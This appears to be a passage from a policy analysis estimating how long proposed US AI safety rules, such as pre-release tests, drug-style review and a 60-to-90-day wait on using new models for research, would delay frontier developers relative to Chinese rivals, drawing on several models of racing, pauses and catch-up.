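For drug-style approval, the low figure is half a month, or 12.5 percent of a four-month cycle. The central figure is a ten-month review. The high figure is about 16 months, which is a 12-month review lengthened by 34 percent because approval takes that much longer for the first medical device of a new kind. The central and high cases both use six months as the time to fix, because a drug that fails its first round may go through a second with a six-month target.

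The low estimate for an environmental-style review is a fifth of a four-month cycle, because reviews took about a fifth of the planned duration of Forest Service projects. The central estimate adds 5.3 months for lawsuits to the median review time. The high estimate combines the 3.8-year mean with the 64 percent lawsuit rate for solar projects. The estimates include no separate time for fixes, because NEPA does not require any.

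The first two rules would cause delays that are small compared with the lead over China, which most estimates put at four to seven months. Even the high estimates of those delays, including fixes, are about a third of a six-month lead or half of a four-month one. Under drug-style approval at its original length, however, a Chinese company six months behind could put an equivalent model on sale four months before the American developer had permission to launch. The American company would still have the better model internally, so it would lose its market lead but not necessarily its research lead.

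American companies have recently been between a few days and three and a half months apart, so a three-week delay to only one of them could decide which is first. A rule that covers all of them can change their order only if it delays some more than others. In the central case, a company whose model has a flaw loses 35 days and a rival with a clean model loses 21, so the first company loses two weeks relative to its rival.

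For the two short tests, the overlap share affects the result most. Cutting it from 90 percent to zero adds 25 days to a 28-day test, while the longest waiting time adds 13 days and the highest average fix adds 21. For drug-style and environmental-style reviews, the length of the review matters most, and the range is wide mainly because the low case uses the share and the others use the absolute length. Whether the rule covers research matters more than any of these inputs, because it determines whether the delay recurs with every model.

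### The 60-to-90-day wait

Amodei's November proposal would restrict research directly. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend that period substantially. The developer could still sell the new model, and its researchers could keep using the previous one, so the wait would set the developer back less than a pause of the same length.

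The time lost depends on how much the new model would speed up research. If it would speed up the work by 10 percent, a team that goes without it for 60 days loses five or six days of progress. Three such models a year add up to about half a month, the low figure in the table. If the new model would double the speed of research, the team loses 30 days per model.

Lifland estimated the delay with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. He assumed that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which he calls a generous assumption. AI that fully automates AI research then arrives a median of about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives three and a half to five months later. The second delay is longer than the wait, presumably because each late model also delays its successors. Lifland stresses that both figures are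 the middle of wide distributions. A rule that covered only large jumps in ability, as Amodei's wording implies, would cause less delay.

A five-month delay would use up all of a four-month lead and most of a seven-month one if Chinese developers kept their pace. The 60-to-90-day wait is therefore the only current proposal among the five that could lose the United States its first place, although it is nominally only two or three times as long as the government's 30-day window.

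Anthropic's voluntary version lasts 14 days and could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Lifland expects that applying it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the offer as hopelessly small. He supposes that dangerously capable AI is six generations of Claude away, in which case the 14-day waits would delay it by 12 weeks even if all research stopped during them.

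Others at the AI Futures Project have suggested stronger versions. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that, for AI research, developers use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) consider a cap on the share of computing power used to improve capabilities about as good as such a lag or slightly better, because a cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect later. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a cap of 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the rapid self-improvement of AI by about a year. Before the cap, the company in their example uses 64 percent of its computing power to improve capabilities.

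### How a lead becomes an affordable delay

The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could delay for longer than its lead over China without losing that lead. It puts the lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped. Much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American methods, and Chinese developers would gain less and less from either as they approached the stalled frontier.

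Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turned this argument into a formula. In his model, a follower's own research adds a fixed amount of progress each month, and copying closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. When the leader halts, copying slows as the gap narrows, until only the follower's own research is left. The catch-up time divided by the original lead equals (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*, where *u* is the speed of copying divided by the speed of the follower's own research when the halt begins. If copying is four times as fast as the follower's own research at that point, the ratio is 5 × 1.61 ÷ 4, or about 2, so a leader six months ahead could halt for about 12 months before the follower caught up.

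Gan took the AI Futures Project's one-year estimate as given and worked out how much copying it implies. Copying would have to supply 94 percent of the follower's progress with a lead of four months, 80 percent with six months and 58 percent with eight. He did not measure how much China copies, so the formula cannot confirm the one-year estimate.

The possible halt is shorter if less of China's progress comes from copying. A six-month lead would allow a halt of 8.3 months if copying supplied half of that progress, but only six months if it supplied none. Nobody has measured the share, so a careful planner would not count on a halt longer than the lead. Chinese companies could also get more computing power. In Gan's scenario, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, less than the lead, because its own research is much faster.

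In the model, slowing down is safer than stopping because the leader keeps its place for good as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. Gan's scenario puts that speed at 13 percent of the leader's full speed at the same level of ability. But the gap still shrinks when the leader slows, which leaves less time for any later pause. Delaying the models used for research lowers the leader's own risk of catastrophe in this scenario but raises the world's, because it slows the leader most in the last stage, when an unrestrained follower can catch up at a dangerously high level of ability.

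There is also a limit to how much lead a lag can use up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a "takeoff" from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months. A 21-month lag on research models delays the end by 12 months, using up a year of lead. By the same equations, if developers could never use anything newer than the first milestone's model for research, the takeoff would still take only about 30 months, because computing power keeps doubling every six months. In such a model, the first months of a lag probably use up the most lead.

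Parrack is more optimistic about the lead. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal ability. A leader that fast could quickly recover a lost month. But if that advantage had translated fully into faster progress, the American lead would have grown by almost 11 months a year. Instead, the measured gap has stayed between about four and seven months on average since 2023. Copying probably offsets most of the advantage, or the estimate is too high.

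Parrack also argues that a steadier pace can prevent longer interruptions. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A test that catches a flaw early could save more time than it takes, and the formula would then subtract the time saved from the test's delay. If a three-week delay had a one-in-four chance of preventing a three-month setback, it would on average save about as much time as it took. Nobody has enough data to estimate that chance, but the argument is a good reason not to count a test's whole delay as lost time.

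These calculations assume a rival that never slows down. Two other models from autumn 2026 deal with when competitors would slow down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose their speeds while safety measures improve at a fixed rate. A firm that gets ahead of those measures exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. Among the kind of outcomes the paper mainly studies, only a race is stable if the risk is low, and only restraint is stable if it is high. In between, either can happen.

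In Gan's model of agreements, two countries can hold each other to a pause only while each has time to respond to cheating. That time shrinks as computing power grows. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two, and voluntary cooperation breaks down after almost 19 months. Cheaper monitoring would make cooperation last longer. These dates depend on payoffs that Gan invented for illustration, so the trend is more reliable than the numbers.

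### Friction and growing scope

Krishnan objects that compliance slows every round of work in ways a budget does not capture. The same arithmetic can include this friction. If it makes each step of research 5 percent slower, the company loses about 0.6 months a year, five times the loss from a 1 percent overhead. Friction would have to slow everything by 25 percent to lose the company as much time as a one-month gate in series. Nobody has measured the friction, but a loss of half a month a year is plausible, and over three years that would exceed the loss from a 20-business-day test in the central case.

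Critics also object that the rules could favor large companies. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported, and Fudenberg and Koh mention similar warnings that intervention could mainly protect large companies' profits. The overhead does weigh more on small developers. Testing that costs 2.5 percent as much as a $1 billion training run could set a company back by up to nine days of progress a year. That is still a short delay, and a threshold based on computing power would exempt most small firms. The objection is stronger against rules that require a large legal and compliance staff.

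A bigger risk to the estimate is that the rule grows over time. FDA approval times almost quadrupled after the 1962 law. If the 30-day government window grew by the same factor, to 116 days, and launch preparation stayed the same, the central estimate of the delay would be about three and a half months, more than half of a six-month lead. Amodei's waiting period could also grow, since the agency could extend it.

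A legal time limit prevents this only if someone enforces it. The FDA nearly always meets its targets, but most of the impact statements that agencies finished in 2024 took longer than the two years the law now allows. If a testing law allowed the developer to launch when the time ran out, the limit would be much harder to ignore, but a slow or understaffed agency would then let untested models through.

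### Too little delay, or delay in the wrong place

The AI Futures Project sees the short delay from testing as a weakness, because three weeks before a release would make almost no difference. Lifland supports mandatory tests, outside audits and evaluators inside companies. But he thinks making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so only an international agreement could provide enough time. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States could gain a year or so at most by acting alone.

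The estimate supports the premise of this criticism, that tests and audits do not slow developers much. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reaches the same conclusion from a model of competing companies. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Gan finds that such an accord does not slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster. In his scenario, three racing companies complete the takeoff in 18 months, while a common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months. The 18 months is an assumption, and Gan fitted the strength of the competition to match it.

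A test can also find a flaw in a particular model, which extra time alone cannot do. Its value depends mainly on how often it finds such flaws, not on how long it takes. Lawmakers who want more time for safety research need a different rule, such as a cap or a waiting period.

The time needed depends on how quickly safety research reduces risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on risk can keep up. In Gan's model of deadlines, one year of delay cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project for development at full speed, to 8 percent. This assumes that the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, and later gives that research every chip that development doesn't need. It also requires safety research to be at least 69 percent as productive as Gan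 assumes, and nobody has measured its productivity. The AI Futures Project evidently expects much lower productivity, since Lifland doubts that the field is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI.

Testing before release also leaves a gap, as Apollo's chief executive pointed out, because a developer may already be using the model inside the company. Amodei's plan would close this gap by requiring a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and by letting the government block either step.

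Closing the gap means testing each model before the company uses it in research, rather than before release. The time lost again depends on how useful the new model is. If a 28-day test delayed a model that would have sped up research by 10 percent, the company would lose two or three days per model, or about a week a year. If the model would have doubled the speed of research, the company would lose two weeks per model, or about six weeks a year. The delay is therefore smallest now and will grow as AI does more of the research.

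In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when rivals can see each other's abilities only after a lag, because a company can build a larger secret lead before anyone responds. A safety test required only before release lengthens that lag by as long as it delays the release. Requiring a wait before a developer's own researchers can use a model to build the next one can shorten the lag, because the public may get the model first.
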